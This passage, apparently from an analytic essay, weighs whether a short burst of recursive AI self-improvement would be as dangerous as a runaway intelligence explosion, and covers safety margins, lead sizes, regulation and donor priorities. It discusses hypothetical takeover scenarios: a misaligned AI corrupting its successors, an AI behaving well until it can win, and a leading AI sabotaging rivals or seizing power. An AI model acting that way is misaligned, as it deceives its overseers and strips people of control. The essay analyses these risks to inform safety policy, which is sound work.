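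- **People need to act now.** If the danger is far away, safety methods designed for today's AI may not work on later kinds. Future generations will also know more, have more money and, if all goes well, have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

### How a short burst could be dangerous

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson describe the weak version as "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety as the strong one. The simplest argument for this is that safety depends on whether precautions are ready before dangerous abilities arrive. A burst of progress could bring those abilities within a year or two, and whether growth continued after that would not change whether the precautions had been ready in time.

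Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous ability is four years away and the research needed to control it will take three. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up both kinds of research.

| Capabilities research | Safety research | Dangerous ability arrives after | Safety research finishes after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 48 months | 36 months | 12 months early |
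| 5 times faster | 5 times faster | 9.6 months | 7.2 months | 2.4 months early |
| 5 times faster | 3 times faster | 9.6 months | 12 months | 2.4 months late |

Even if safety research keeps up, the margin shrinks from a year to ten weeks. A company might need all ten weeks for an outside review, and a government could hardly pass a law in that time.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation within companies or society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues think the balance will differ between fields. In hacking, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they could speed up together. Elsewhere, defences depend more on slow work in the physical world. For example, an AI might help someone design a dangerous virus in days, but people would still need months to test and manufacture a vaccine.

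Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up safety research too. The evidence in the last section supports this mainly for safety problems with a clear score.

Ord gives three more reasons for concern. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. The leading company would also get further ahead of its rivals, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. None of these dangers requires the loop to continue for long. For example, if a misaligned AI corrupts its successors during a burst, they remain corrupted after progress slows.

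There are dangers besides misaligned AI. Chan and colleagues warn that if governments automate their main functions, anyone who wants to seize power will need fewer people to cooperate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a few years, with new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to claim resources in space. The weak version requires much less, since five years of AI progress in one year need not bring a century of progress in everything else.

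AI researchers seem to worry more about speed than about a single winner. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers the 25 interviews described in the last section. In 17 of them, the fear came up that AI would develop faster than people can understand or control it, while the concentration of power came up in only six.

### Would the leader stay ahead?

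The weak version helps with Thorstad's hurdle about control, but only for a while. The table shows the intelligence of the leader's AI as a multiple of the rival's, if the rival follows exactly the same path three months behind. It covers both the burst and the runaway from the earlier section on the two versions.

| | Burst | Runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Before either begins | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| End of year 1 | 1.66 | 1.22 |
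| End of year 2 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| End of year 3 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| End of year 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A three-month lead eventually becomes overwhelming in the runaway, but in the burst it stays at its largest for about nine months, then shrinks as the rival goes through its own burst. The leader could use those months to sabotage the rival or seize power, but it would have to act quickly, with a much smaller advantage than Bostrom had in mind.

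This difference also affects whether anyone should start the loop. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses that choice as a game with another party facing the same decision, and argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. On the figures above, a company that expects a runaway has a strong reason to start first, while one that expects a burst loses less by waiting. Belief in the strong version could therefore itself make a reckless race more likely.

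However, an argument for existential risk may not depend on a singleton. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a route in which AI systems gradually acquire power and resources because they are far more intelligent than people. Many systems could do this together, with none dominating the rest.

### How capable is capable enough?

AI could still far surpass humans even if the strong version is false. In the burst, intelligence levels off at about 17 times that of the best human researchers, and there could be very many copies. But that result depends on the starting point. Five years of progress in one year might produce something dangerous if it starts from AI that matches the best researchers, but something merely useful if it starts much lower. The weak version is a claim about speed, so its defenders need a separate argument about what the resulting systems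 could do.

AI Impacts suggests that highly destructive ideas might be within reach of minds only slightly better than ours, though nobody knows whether such ideas exist. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares, treats it as an open question whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Thorstad's comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it looks, because a hostile AI, unlike a bomb, could observe who had survived and make new plans. A permanent loss of control over humanity's future would also be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Still, he is right that listing an AI's harmful abilities doesn't show how it would use them to gain permanent control, and the weak version doesn't explain this either.

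### If superhuman AI arrives slowly

Yudkowsky's argument no longer relies on an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, he and Soares write that their argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us, and that it "doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly". In the book's story of human extinction, the AI considers rapid self-improvement but puts it off because it can't yet ensure that its successor would share its goals.

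If they are right, refuting both versions would not remove the danger. But speed affects how many chances people get to notice and correct a mistake. When AI improves slowly, developers can study each system before they build a slightly more capable one. This helps only if the problem appears in the earlier systems. An AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to win would give little warning however slowly it improved, so the disagreement is largely about whether weaker systems will fail visibly.

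Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility of sudden jumps makes early action more important. They compare AI to the journey to the moon. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway there and two days to complete the rest. Someone who waited for the halfway point before taking the project seriously would have had almost no time left.

A burst would have a similar effect. If AI improves five times faster than before, a law that takes two years to write and pass will be as out of date when it comes into force as one that took ten years would have been before the burst. People would therefore have to prepare before the burst begins.

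The weak version doesn't establish urgency on its own, because it predicts how fast a burst would be, not when it will start. A burst in 2090 would leave plenty of time to prepare. But even Ege Erdil, who is relatively cautious, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is too soon to leave the problem to future generations. Thorstad's worry about outdated safety methods is harder to answer. If AI changes as much in one year as it used to in five, methods that work at the start of a burst may fail before it ends.

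### Rules for a fast loop

Many of the dangers of a burst could arise inside a company before it releases anything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules that apply only when a company releases a model publicly don't cover automated research. Ord lists some rules that could cover it, including careful monitoring, human control, limits on how much AI capability can rise per month, and compulsory pauses when it reaches certain levels.

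A monthly limit would be useful whichever version is true, since it would slow a burst of growth as well as runaway growth. But a regulator would need a measure of capability to enforce it, and earlier sections showed how much the choice of scale affects the apparent growth rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues saw a general problem with red lines: the more concrete they are, the less they have to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion.

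### Hopes for a post-singularity world

Doubt about the strong version also weakens some optimistic predictions. Chalmers and others have suggested that after a singularity people could upload their minds to computers and live for a very long time. A short burst of AI progress would not by itself make uploading possible. Companies already offer to preserve brains for future uploading, but Thorstad observes that the later uploading arrives, the more likely today's preservation methods are to fail or the companies to go out of business. The date matters even more to anyone considering preservation while still alive, because the procedure is fatal.

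Thorstad also discusses the fear that runaway economic growth would leave a few technology companies in control of most of the economy and human workers unable to demand even subsistence wages. One proposed remedy is a windfall clause, which requires companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks such clauses are less urgent if AI develops more slowly or less dramatically. That is true up to a point, but AI doesn't have to be a thousand times as intelligent as people to take their jobs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, explosive growth requires AI that can replace human workers, so there can be a case for a windfall clause even if the strong version is false.

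### Where donors should give

Thorstad's practical objection to belief in an intelligence explosion is that it leads donors to move money from global health to AI safety. In his interview with Into AI Safety, he said that movements such as effective altruism had redirected "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars" a year, when about $5,000 can save a life. The podcast's host put total funding for AI safety in 2024 at roughly $180 million, so "billions" looks too high for that year. By comparison, private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion.

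Thorstad also argues that many longtermists, who give priority to improving the far future, depend on a singularity without admitting it. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive for four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to only five. Preventing extinction now is worth vastly more if the risk later falls to almost nothing. According to Thorstad, the most popular reason for expecting such a fall is that superintelligent AI will protect us, which requires the strong version. A burst of improvement that levels off might not produce AI that could do this.

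Donors who care only about people alive today can ignore that argument. At $5,000 a life, $180 million would save 36,000 people. Spent on AI safety, the same money would do as much good if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 230,000. That is a fairly small reduction if the risk is even 1 percent, and achieving it doesn't require the strong version to be true. But nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, while donors have good evidence that malaria nets save lives.
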